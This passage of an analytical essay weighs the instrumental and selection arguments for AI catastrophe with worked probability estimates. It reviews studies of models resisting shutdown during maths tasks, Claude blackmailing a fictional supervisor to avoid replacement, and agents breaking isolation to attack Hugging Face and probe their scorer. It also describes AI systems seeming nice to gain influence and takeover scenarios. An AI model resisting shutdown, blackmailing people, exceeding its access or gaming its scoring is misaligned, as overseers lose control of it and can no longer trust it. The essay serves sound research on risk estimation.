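Training may instead favour policies that want a high score for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes this as a natural possibility because the goal is simple and avoids unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A policy with this goal already has a reason to perform well, whereas one that wants paperclips must first work out that a high score will help it get them. Selection could therefore produce systems that have unintended goals but do not fit Christiano's paperclip example.

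### From useful systems to a loss of control

*What failure looks like* argues that influence-seekers will be hard to remove if they survive training. If overseers give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get influence. Overseers can suppress influence-seekers as long as they understand more than the systems do. After that, they will need AI systems to check for them, and those systems may be influence-seekers too.

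Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised a different objection to the final step in the comments. He pointed out that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at once, which the world might not recover from, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that simultaneous coups can happen without close coordination, as when many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period. He thought most leaders today refrain because a coup would not serve their aims better than the power they already have.

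Ngo's objection resembles the earlier calculation about takeover, in which an agent that does well under human control will attempt takeover only if its chance of success is high. The objection applies only to the instrumental part of the route, since training could still fill the economy with influence-seekers even if none of them ever found it worthwhile to turn on people.

When two arguments describe stages of the same route to catastrophe, the probabilities of the stages multiply. Suppose there is a 50% chance that training produces a capable influence-seeking policy, a 40% chance that selection then preserves it, and a 50% chance that it later causes a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe by this route is 10%. A forecaster who listed it as a 10% instrumental risk and again as a 10% selection risk would count the same futures twice.

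Refuting either argument's stage would rule out the route, but an argument that supplies a missing stage can also be very persuasive. Suppose a reader thought selection would preserve such a policy only 10% of the time, which put the whole route at 2.5%. If the selection argument convinces her that the figure is 40%, her estimate for the route quadruples to 10%. The argument raises her estimate this much because she already accepted the instrumental stages.

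### One dominant system or many

Hendrycks contrasts a single fanatical optimiser that destroys humanity with evolutionary forces that gradually erode humanity's position. He thinks the first scenario assumes an almost overnight leap in ability. He instead expects many useful AI systems to spread and improve gradually, partly because they can specialise and work in parallel.

These pictures can't both be true at the same time, because either one AI system is far more powerful than all the others or none is. Over time, though, one situation can turn into the other.

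One system could end up controlling a whole population of them. Hendrycks proposes that AI systems band together to restrain any system that seeks too much power, but he admits that this would be useless if one were stronger than all the rest combined. Wei Dai suggested that AI-run companies might merge because copies of the same system can coordinate easily. A country competing with others might let one AI system run its whole economy, and that system might eventually turn on humanity. Christiano thought this would make the risks he described worse without changing their broad outline.

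A system could also copy itself to avoid shutdown, as the instrumental argument predicts. If its copies then changed and competed for computers, selection would begin to act on them.

The world might also stay divided. Carl Shulman imagined AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control, though he thought more extreme outcomes were more likely.

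The instrumental argument can apply to many systems, since each could reason its way to seeking power, and the selection argument can apply to a single system, since selection can act during its training. According to *What failure looks like*, if progress were fast enough, much the same problems would arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

Forecasters therefore need to separate how a catastrophe happens from how it ends. The table shows invented figures for 100 equally likely futures, of which 22 end in catastrophe:

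| What drives the catastrophe | Ends with one system in control | Ends with many systems in control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning alone | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Selection alone | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 22 |

If the endings are permanent, they exclude each other, so the forecaster can add 12% and 10% to get 22%. The mechanisms, however, overlap. Instrumental reasoning plays a part in 16 catastrophes and selection in 16, but ten involve both. Adding the two gives 32%, which is too high because it counts those ten twice. Treating the mechanisms as independent gives about 29%, which is still too high.

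Hendrycks's case for a world of many systems should also lower a reader's estimate of the risk from a single dominant one, because it makes that outcome less likely. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that one system will dominate from the start, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if it does and a 10% risk if it doesn't. Her total risk is 15% + 5% = 20%. Hendrycks then persuades her that there is an 80% chance of a world with many systems and that the risk in such a world is 25%. The many-systems scenario now contributes 20% to her total instead of 5%, and the single-system scenario contributes 6% instead of 15%, so her total should be 26%. If she forgot to lower the 15%, she would get 35%.

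## What observed AI behaviour supports

When an AI system resists shutdown in a test, that is only one observation, even though both the instrumental and selection arguments predict it. The resistance may also have causes that neither argument describes.

A reader might think there is a 20% chance that instrumental reasoning will make AI systems preserve themselves, a 20% chance that selection will, and a 60% chance that they won't preserve themselves. (For simplicity, this assumes the two causes never operate together.) She might also expect a test to find resistance 60% of the time if AI systems are heading towards self-preservation, whatever the cause, and 20% of the time if they aren't.

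The test finds resistance. The probability of each cause rises from 20% to 33%, so the probability of the arguments' shared conclusion rises from 40% to 67%. The two causes remain equally likely, because the result was equally probable under each. If she raised her confidence once because the result fits the instrumental argument, and again because it fits the selection argument, she would reach 86%. That figure would be right after two independent tests, but she has seen only one.

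Her answer also depends on how often harmless systems resist shutdown in tests. If they resist 40% of the time instead of 20%, the same result raises her probability for the shared conclusion only to 50%. Much of the debate over the 2025 and 2026 experiments is about this rate of resistance.

### Four explanations for resistance

An AI agent may stall its own replacement because stalling helps it finish its task. This is means-end reasoning, as the instrumental argument predicts.

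The agent may instead have a disposition that training reinforced, such as a habit of working through interruptions, which might persist when the agent had nothing left to gain. That would be evidence of selection during training, but not of selection in a market.

Language models may also be imitating the people and characters in their training text, such as employees who scheme to keep their jobs and fictional computers that beg for their lives. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), which describes survival simulations with language-model agents, compares this text to a "genetic memory" of human strategy. People evolved to fear death, so a model that copies frightened people acquires this motive, or at least the behaviour that goes with it, without any selection among AI systems. This weakens the optimists' argument that AI systems won't try to survive because they did not evolve.

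Finally, the instructions may be ambiguous. If the wholesaler's managers tell their purchasing agent to reach its target by December and to cooperate with the handover, but not which matters more, the agent may guess wrongly and delay the handover. This explanation overlaps with means-end reasoning, since the agent still delays in order to reach its target. But the two explanations make different predictions about what the agent would do if the managers made their priorities clear.

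### Shutdown during a maths test

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines the most comprehensive shutdown experiment he knows of, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they told each model that the next use of the command would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

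Thorstad notes that this resistance is not very surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered the figure only to 67%. Its resistance fell to 2% when they told it that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

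Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025, *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*). The team used a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if it accepted the shutdown at once. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
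| Advance warning of a possible shutdown, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace Gemini and that Gemini will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after Gemini has finished its task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in samples of 500 runs.

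The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in a third of the runs where the model failed to comply with the original instructions, and in 89% of such runs in the version with an advance warning.

The instrumental argument also predicts the result in the last row of the table, since the task is over. In the comments on the post, a critic argued that the models had probably recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow from a general form of instrumental convergence. In the narrow form, a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the model's current task. In the general form, training has given the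 model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought the narrow form was enough to explain the results.

The critic answered that the general form was unnecessary, since a model could rediscover that survival is useful with each new task. The researcher thought this would still be much safer, because developers who can set a model's goal for each task can also set a rule that overrides it.

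The data fit both readings. Under either one, the experiments support the premises that survival can help a system achieve its goal and that the system can recognise this. But they count against the premise that nothing else the system values outweighs the benefit of surviving, at least when these models have clear instructions.

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He denies that this gives much reason to expect resistance when a system's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task with no serious harm at stake. A model that ignores a shutdown notice to finish some sums might still stop if it recognised that carrying on would kill people.

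Thorstad adds that the problem was largely with one of the 13 models, Grok 4, and that DeepMind's clearer instructions eliminated resistance. However, DeepMind didn't report testing those instructions on Grok 4, which had been the hardest to stop from resisting.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of tests, with Claude Opus 4 having the highest rate.

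In one variation of the experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement system had the same goals as they did. Most models still resorted to blackmail. A model has little instrumental reason to resist a successor that shares its goals, so this result is evidence that instrumental reasoning doesn't fully explain the blackmail.

The models' resistance to replacement could still be instrumental. Some wrote that they could not verify the claim about the replacement's goals, and a model that distrusts its successor has a reason to resist. Others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and a desire to survive.

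In his essay for Human Progress, Boudry reads the blackmail as role-play. He notes that the scenario practically invited it, with sympathetic colleagues discussing the shutdown as though it were a friend's execution. A model that continues stories the way people write them would probably continue this one with blackmail. He is not entirely reassured, because a model that can slip into such a role could do real harm. He would therefore not give today's agents unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account.

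In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated two possible origins of Claude's behaviour in the blackmail scenario. Training might have accidentally encouraged it, or safety training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text. They favour the second. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas the blackmail scenario required it to act on its own using software tools.

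Part of their evidence is that Claude behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They also trained models on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well, which reduced misconduct even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

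Anthropic attributed the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The success of the stories is only indirect evidence for this, because good stories might suppress a disposition that came from somewhere else. The effect of further training with rewards is stronger evidence, since it improved the models' behaviour and should have made the problem worse if rewards had caused it.

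Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. However, it had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes recent models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, so a perfect score on the blackmail test does not mean a model is safe.

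Researchers can also deliberately train a model to show self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on answers defending its continued operation, for example by citing the unfinished work that would be lost. Another model then questioned it for up to eight turns in scenarios such as shutdown and replacement. Training on answers that gave the model a personal stake in continuing produced the strongest self-preservation. The experiment does not show that ordinary training produces this disposition by accident.

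*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. It rates self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies gave strong reason to expect its results to hold in real use, and the systems they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier. According to the review, realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly.

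### Selection among language-model agents

The experiments so far tested individual models, so they could not show a trait spreading through a population. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tried to observe this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They started each run with 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question and earned 100 units of currency. The researchers replaced agents that went bankrupt with new ones, which received altered copies of the most profitable survivors' instructions.

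In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, they paid nothing for mistakes but one unit for each *token*, a word or piece of a word, that they wrote. In a comparison group with no payments, the researchers removed and copied agents at random. They ran each version ten times.

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
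| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Each agent began with 1,000 units. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens a round would lose 209 units each time and go bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote 160 would last until the seventeenth. Agents that did not write out their reasoning therefore survived longer, although they usually got the answer wrong. By the end, their instructions included lines such as "You are a silent calculator".

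None of the agents knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so they could not have planned this. Under random removal, the changes were not statistically significant and accuracy moved in the opposite direction, so the random rewriting of instructions does not explain the collapse.

This is good evidence that selection can spread an undesirable trait that nobody rewards directly. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the result to selfishness in Hendrycks's sense, because the agents kept their costs down while giving useless answers. But the agents did not seek power, and the same process produced accurate agents when the market penalised mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that customers who checked the answers would soon stop paying for bad ones, but point out that in some fields people cannot check an AI system's work, or don't bother.

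*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes a game in which agents could give up resources to help one another. The more successful half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and rose slightly among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, while GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to cooperate. The experiment had no comparison group with random survival, so some of the change may have come from how the models write new strategies rather than from selection.

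Newer models look more cooperative. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports simulations based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Cooperative strategies had the advantage in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

The kind of competition also affects how often agents attack. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, attacks made up 9% to 14% of actions under moderate pressure to survive, but disappeared when every agent survived and they competed for mates instead. This may not be an effect of selection, because the agents could read about their environment and adjust their behaviour without inheriting anything.

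Selection has therefore favoured cooperation in some populations and careless work in others. None of these experiments measured whether resistance to human control spreads, so they support the mechanism behind the selection argument more than its prediction about self-preservation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In a summary of the investigation,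 Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The incident partly fits the instrumental argument, because the agents sought unauthorised information and access to help them get a passing score. But survival does not seem to have been their aim. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and METR found that agents joined partly because of a general inclination to help their "peers".

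The incident provides less evidence about selection. Agents passed methods to each other through messages, which is different from people keeping and copying the agents that use those methods. Training might have reinforced the agents' persistence, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

The 700 agents provide fewer than 700 independent pieces of evidence, because most of the activity came from a single model and the agents read and answered one another's messages. An agent that joined after reading that others had joined adds little to the evidence from the earlier ones.

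### Predictions that separate the arguments

To find out why a system resists shutdown, researchers can change one condition at a time and see whether the resistance continues. The four explanations make different predictions:

| Change to the test | Means-end reasoning | Disposition from training | Imitation | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system finishes its task before shutdown | Resistance stops | It continues | It depends on the story | Resistance stops |
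| A successor that the system trusts has the same goal | Resistance falls | It continues | It depends on the story | Little change |
| The instructions rank shutdown above the task | Resistance stops if obeying matters more to the system | It may continue | It depends on the story | Resistance stops |
| The original training text shows AI systems accepting shutdown | Little change | Little change | Resistance falls | Little change |

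The maths test included the first and third changes, and resistance disappeared both times. This is evidence against a strong, fixed disposition to resist in the models DeepMind tested. Anthropic's blackmail scenario included something like the second change, and resistance often continued, although the models did not always trust the successor. The two experiments used different models and very different scenarios, so resistance may have had a different cause in each.

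Researchers can also test for self-preservation by looking for a double standard. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model judges whether to replace one AI system with another. The model is the system in use in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. If it exaggerates the drawbacks of switching only when it is the system in use, the researchers infer a bias towards self-preservation. The test can reveal this bias even if the model never mentions survival, but it can't show whether the bias came from reasoning, training or imitation.

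Testing the selection argument requires observing several generations of agents. Researchers could set up two populations of purchasing agents. In the first, customers would decide which agents to renew, and in the second, agents would be removed at random. If the share of agents that resisted replacement rose from 10% to 60% in the first population but stayed near 10% in the second, selection would be the natural explanation.

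To test whether the resistance itself led customers to keep agents longer, researchers could add it to some agents at random and see whether customers kept those agents longer than the others.

Both mechanisms might be at work. If selection favoured agents that were good at means-end reasoning, resistance would become more common over the generations, but each agent would stop resisting once it had finished its task. A reader could then count these findings as separate evidence, because the spread of resistance would support selection and its disappearance after the task would support instrumental reasoning.

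## How published risk estimates use the two arguments

Before raising a published estimate of AI risk because of the selection argument, a reader needs to know which arguments the estimate already accounts for.

Some forecasters publish an *itemised estimate*, which they calculate by giving each step of an argument a probability and multiplying the probabilities. Others publish an *all-things-considered judgement*, a single figure that reflects everything the forecaster believes. A survey collects such figures from many people and doesn't have to ask for their reasons.

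Neither Carlsmith's 2021 report nor *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, counts the two arguments separately, which would mean assigning one probability to catastrophe through instrumental reasoning and another to catastrophe through selection, then combining them. Dan Hendrycks's reported figure has no breakdown. The two itemised estimates therefore don't add the same risk twice, but they also don't show how much the selection argument contributes.

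### Carlsmith's chain

Carlsmith estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power in ways nobody intended. He considers systems that make plans, understand how power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Each probability in the middle column assumes that the premises above it are true.

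| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
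| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so it is unclear which of them he had come to think more likely. Hendrycks's paper came out the following year, so it cannot explain the rise.

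Carlsmith's chain of premises uses both competition and instrumental reasoning. He gives premise 2 a probability of 80%, mainly because systems that plan are useful. Competition matters more in the later premises, where it pushes developers to deploy risky systems. Instrumental convergence is his main reason for expecting a system with faulty objectives to seek power.

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises instead of adding them, so he doesn't count the risk from competition several times, even though competition affects several premises. His total would rise only from 5.1% to 6.4% if strong incentives were certain, and it would be zero if no system ever sought power, however strong the incentives were.

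An appendix to the report shows how the premises affect one another. Carlsmith shortens the argument there to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The 35% is for the difficulty of alignment, which he puts at 40% in the longer version. He lowers it because the shorter version does not assume strong incentives, and without them a risky system is less likely to look attractive.

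Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Suppose a forecaster gives premise 5 a probability of 40%, but would give it 60% if she fully imagined a world where AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage. Correcting this would raise the combined probability from 5.1% to 7.7%. Using many premises can also bias the result downward, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Ten premises at 90% each give a combined probability of only 35%.

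None of the six premises is about selection among AI products, but selection during training already has some influence on premise 3. Carlsmith expects alignment to be hard partly because developers search for high-scoring systems without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. A reader who added a separate risk from selection during training might therefore count part of premise 3 twice.

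Selection in a market, or among escaped programs, is a better candidate for an addition to Carlsmith's estimate. Carlsmith acknowledges that catastrophes could happen even if some of his six premises were false, for example if systems that don't meet his definition sought power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises, but he doesn't say how much of this, if any, is for selection.

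### Adding a selection route

Suppose a selection route also has six premises, with the same probabilities as Carlsmith's, which multiply to 5.1%. If the two routes were independent, the chance that at least one led to catastrophe would be 10.0%. The table applies the formula for routes with a shared premise, treating all the shared premises as a single premise whose probability is their product.

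| Premises the routes share | Chance that the shared premises are true | Chance of each route, if they are | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| 1 and 2 | 52% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 20.8% | 24.7% | 9.0% |
| 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 8.3% | 61.8% | 7.1% |
| All six | 5.1% | 100% | 5.1% |

These figures are illustrative. Carlsmith gives no probability for a selection route, and nothing in his report suggests it would be as strong as the instrumental one.

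Sharing the first two premises lowers the total by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because the correction applies only when both routes succeed. Even if both premises are true, that happens less than 1% of the time.

The correction is larger when the routes share the most doubtful premises. If they also share the difficulty of alignment and the step to full disempowerment, each has a 61.8% chance of succeeding when the shared premises hold. The routes then usually succeed or fail together, and the selection route adds 2 percentage points instead of almost 5.

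The earlier comparison of conditions helps show which row is most realistic. Under both arguments, catastrophe requires a weak human veto, which suggests that they share most of the doubt about premise 5. The instrumental argument requires an alignment failure, while such a failure only makes the selection argument more probable, so they partly share premise 3. If they shared premise 5 but not premise 3, the total would still be 9.0%, because Carlsmith gives both premises 40%. His figures therefore give a plausible total between 7.1% and 9.0%.

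The two arguments may not fully share premises 1 and 2 either. These premises concern systems that plan and understand power, but a program can spread without doing either. The overlap would then be smaller than in the table, although catastrophe would still require capable systems somewhere.

Overlap between the two arguments affects pessimists' risk estimates more. If each of the six premises had a probability of 86%, each route would have a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe. The combined chance from two such routes would be 65% if they were independent, 59% if they shared the first two premises, and 51% if they shared premises 1, 2, 3 and 5.

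Uncertainty about the premises affects Carlsmith's estimate far more than any correction for overlap. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also reports that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* instead starts with the ways humanity might survive and considers how likely each is to fail. AI might never become extremely powerful, either because scientific barriers prevent it (a *technical plateau*) or because humanity bans the necessary research (a *cultural plateau*). If it does become extremely powerful, humanity might survive because the systems have goals that keep them from destroying it (*alignment*), or because people can reliably detect and disable any that lack such goals (*oversight*).

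Catastrophe requires all four safeguards to fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the probability that each safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have failed, then multiply the four probabilities. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the chance of catastrophe is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each one a 10% chance arrives at 66%, and an optimist who gives each one a 90% chance arrives at 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist is overconfident and conclude that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%.

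Their estimates cover a few thousand years and include extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They are therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's for 2070.

"AI Survival Stories" claims that the challenges to each survival story are "structurally independent" of the challenges to the others. For instance, rapid AI progress makes a technical plateau doubtful, and rivalry between countries makes a ban doubtful, so an optimist who answers one of these challenges still has to answer the other.

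This claim does not make the instrumental and selection arguments independent, because Cappelen and colleagues use both against alignment. They list four reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed:

- Companies will give AI systems goals that conflict with some people's interests.
- AI systems will have instrumental reasons to compete with people for resources and control.
- Selection will work against AI systems that are indifferent to people.
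- Present methods of alignment are unconvincing.

A forecaster considers all four reasons and then gives alignment a single probability. She counts any shared premise only once, but her figure doesn't show how much each reason contributed.

The challenges to different safeguards are not completely independent either. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that conflict between AI systems and people would make both alignment and oversight harder. This is compatible with their arithmetic if the forecaster estimates oversight's chance of success on the assumption that alignment has failed.

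### Svarc's objection

The selection argument in *AI Survival Stories* differs from Hendrycks's. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a powerful AI system that has no interest in people and leaves Earth. The laboratories would then keep building systems until they had one they could use. Selection would therefore remove indifferent systems, which are one kind of safe system, but the remaining systems wouldn't necessarily be selfish.

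Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that the selection argument threatens alignment only if systems that are not indifferent to people would destroy humanity. Developers have an incentive to build systems that engage with people, but he thinks they have a much stronger incentive to build systems that don't want to kill anybody. He concludes that the selection argument cannot challenge alignment without the other three reasons.

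If Svarc is right, the selection argument in *AI Survival Stories* rules out one way of being safe, but the other arguments are still needed to show why the remaining systems would be dangerous. It is therefore not a separate route to catastrophe. His objection is less effective against Hendrycks, who gives his own reasons to expect harmful traits to spread, such as the advantage a company gains from a system that will break the law.

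Svarc also thinks the paper's instrumental argument is too weak. He accepts that a wide range of agents might want some power, but points out that a father who needs some power to care for his children won't necessarily keep wanting more. He says that to threaten alignment, the argument would have to show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is an AI system's best chance of getting what it wants overall, even if this destroys humanity. He finds no defence of that claim in the paper. Thorstad makes a similar objection, distinguishing pursuing power from pursuing it catastrophically.

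Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never tried to show that alignment will fail. Their argument requires only that instrumental convergence lower the probability of alignment by "a few percentage points". To judge how many, they would ask how likely an AI system is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely alignment is to fail catastrophically if both happen.

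With invented answers of 50%, 40% and 30%, the instrumental argument lowers the forecaster's probability of alignment by 6 percentage points. If that probability was 50%, it should now be 44%, and her estimate of catastrophe rises from 6.25% to 7%. If the selection argument lowers the probability of alignment by another 6 points because it applies to different futures, the estimate rises to 7.75%. If it applies only to futures where the instrumental argument already counted alignment as failing, the estimate stays at 7%.

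How people treat AI systems also connects the two arguments. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI systems to be more dangerous if people constantly destroy them and replace them with better models. A competitive market could lead people to do this. In the earlier shutdown example, an agent that expected to be shut down anyway had more reason to resist. The constant replacement that lets selection act could therefore also strengthen the instrumental argument.

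### When safeguards depend on each other

Dependence between routes to catastrophe usually makes the total risk lower than a forecaster would estimate by assuming independence. Dependence between safeguards usually makes it higher, because a second safeguard adds less protection if it tends to fail when the first does.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, applies this to the figure of 6.25%. Closing borders and washing hands protect people from Covid separately, since either can work without the other. But people may need aligned AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and if alignment fails, that kind of oversight fails too. Grossi supposes that half the chance of successful oversight depends on aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, the chance that oversight works is then 25% instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe is

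0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%.

Some oversight may also depend on a ban on dangerous research. If a third of the chance of successful oversight depends on aligned AI, a third on a ban and a third on neither, then only the last third remains when both have failed, and the risk rises to 10.4%. Grossi describes the rise from 6.25% to 9.4% as about 33%, but it is an increase of 50%.

The formula in *AI Survival Stories* already requires the probability that each safeguard works given that the earlier ones have failed, so this correction does not refute it. The correction shows how easily someone can write down 50% without taking that condition seriously. Grossi also admits that his method of dividing probabilities equally between possibilities he knows nothing about is controversial.

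Trying to use one safeguard can weaken another. Grossi imagines that an accident prompts a ban and funding for AI research disappears. If somebody builds a powerful system anyway, the methods for controlling it may be out of date. The system might also learn from the record that people had tried to prevent its existence and conclude that they threaten its survival, which would give it an instrumental reason to turn against them.

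### Lower and upper bounds

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, treats Carlsmith's method as giving a lower bound on the risk, because an itemised argument for catastrophe leaves out catastrophes that happen some other way. He treats the survival method as giving an upper bound, because a list of survival stories leaves out futures in which humanity survives for a reason nobody considered. He recommends using both. If a forecaster's lower bound is higher than her upper bound, at least one of her estimates is wrong.

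Someone who accepted both Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10% and the survival estimate of 6.25% would fail this test, unless the two definitions of catastrophe explained the difference. The conflict is worse because the lower figure covers a much longer period.

Dung also suggests that forecasters could add up the probabilities of several "destruction stories", such as misaligned AI systems or people deliberately misusing AI, as long as they adjust each probability to account for the earlier stories not coming true. This comes close to a method for counting the instrumental and selection arguments separately, but Dung does not apply it to them.

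For the routes based on Carlsmith's figures, the method gives different results depending on which premises the routes share. Each route has a probability of 5.1% by itself. Learning that the instrumental route fails lowers the probability of the selection route to 2.1% if they share premises 1, 2, 3 and 5, but only to 4.9% if they share just premises 1 and 2.

Dung says that *AI Survival Stories* neglects some survival stories, including worlds where many superhuman AI systems keep one another in check. Cappelen and colleagues agree to add these worlds as a fifth story. In their simple model, people get everything if a single dominant system is aligned and nothing if it is not. If there are many systems, only some of them aligned, and they bargain peacefully, people get a share of resources roughly equal to the share of systems that are aligned. Most people would prefer a guaranteed half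 of the resources to a 50% chance of getting all of them.

They note that this advantage may disappear if the systems fight instead of bargaining, or if making a system aligned also makes it less capable. According to the selection argument, the aligned share may also shrink, as the share of compliant purchasing agents did in the earlier example. The argument could therefore weaken one reason to expect survival in a world of many AI systems, as well as suggesting a route to catastrophe.

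### What a single figure leaves out

In April 2023, Tyler Cowen reported in Marginal Revolution that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%. Hendrycks has written about misuse, misalignment and races between developers as well as natural selection, so readers can't tell from the figure how much of his worry comes from each.

Forecasters with very different beliefs could give the same risk estimate. One might assign 80% to the selection route and consider every other danger negligible. Another might assign 60% to an instrumental route and 50% to an independent selection route, for a combined risk of 80%. If critics refuted the selection argument, the first forecaster's estimate would fall to almost nothing, but the second's would fall only to 60%.

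A single figure also doesn't show how much a further argument should add. Suppose someone's published estimate is 10%, based entirely on the instrumental argument, and the selection argument alone would also give 10%. The total stays at 10% if all the doubt is about premises the two arguments share, and rises to 19% if none of it is. If the published estimate already included selection, raising it to account for selection would count part of the risk twice.

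Surveys have the same limitation, and they also combine many people's judgements. Cappelen and colleagues say that their estimates fit well with industry surveys of extinction risk, citing one by Grace and colleagues. But similar totals can rest on different reasons. An average of 10% could come from people who all put the risk at 10% because of the instrumental argument, or from a group in which half worry only about the instrumental argument and half only about the selection argument.

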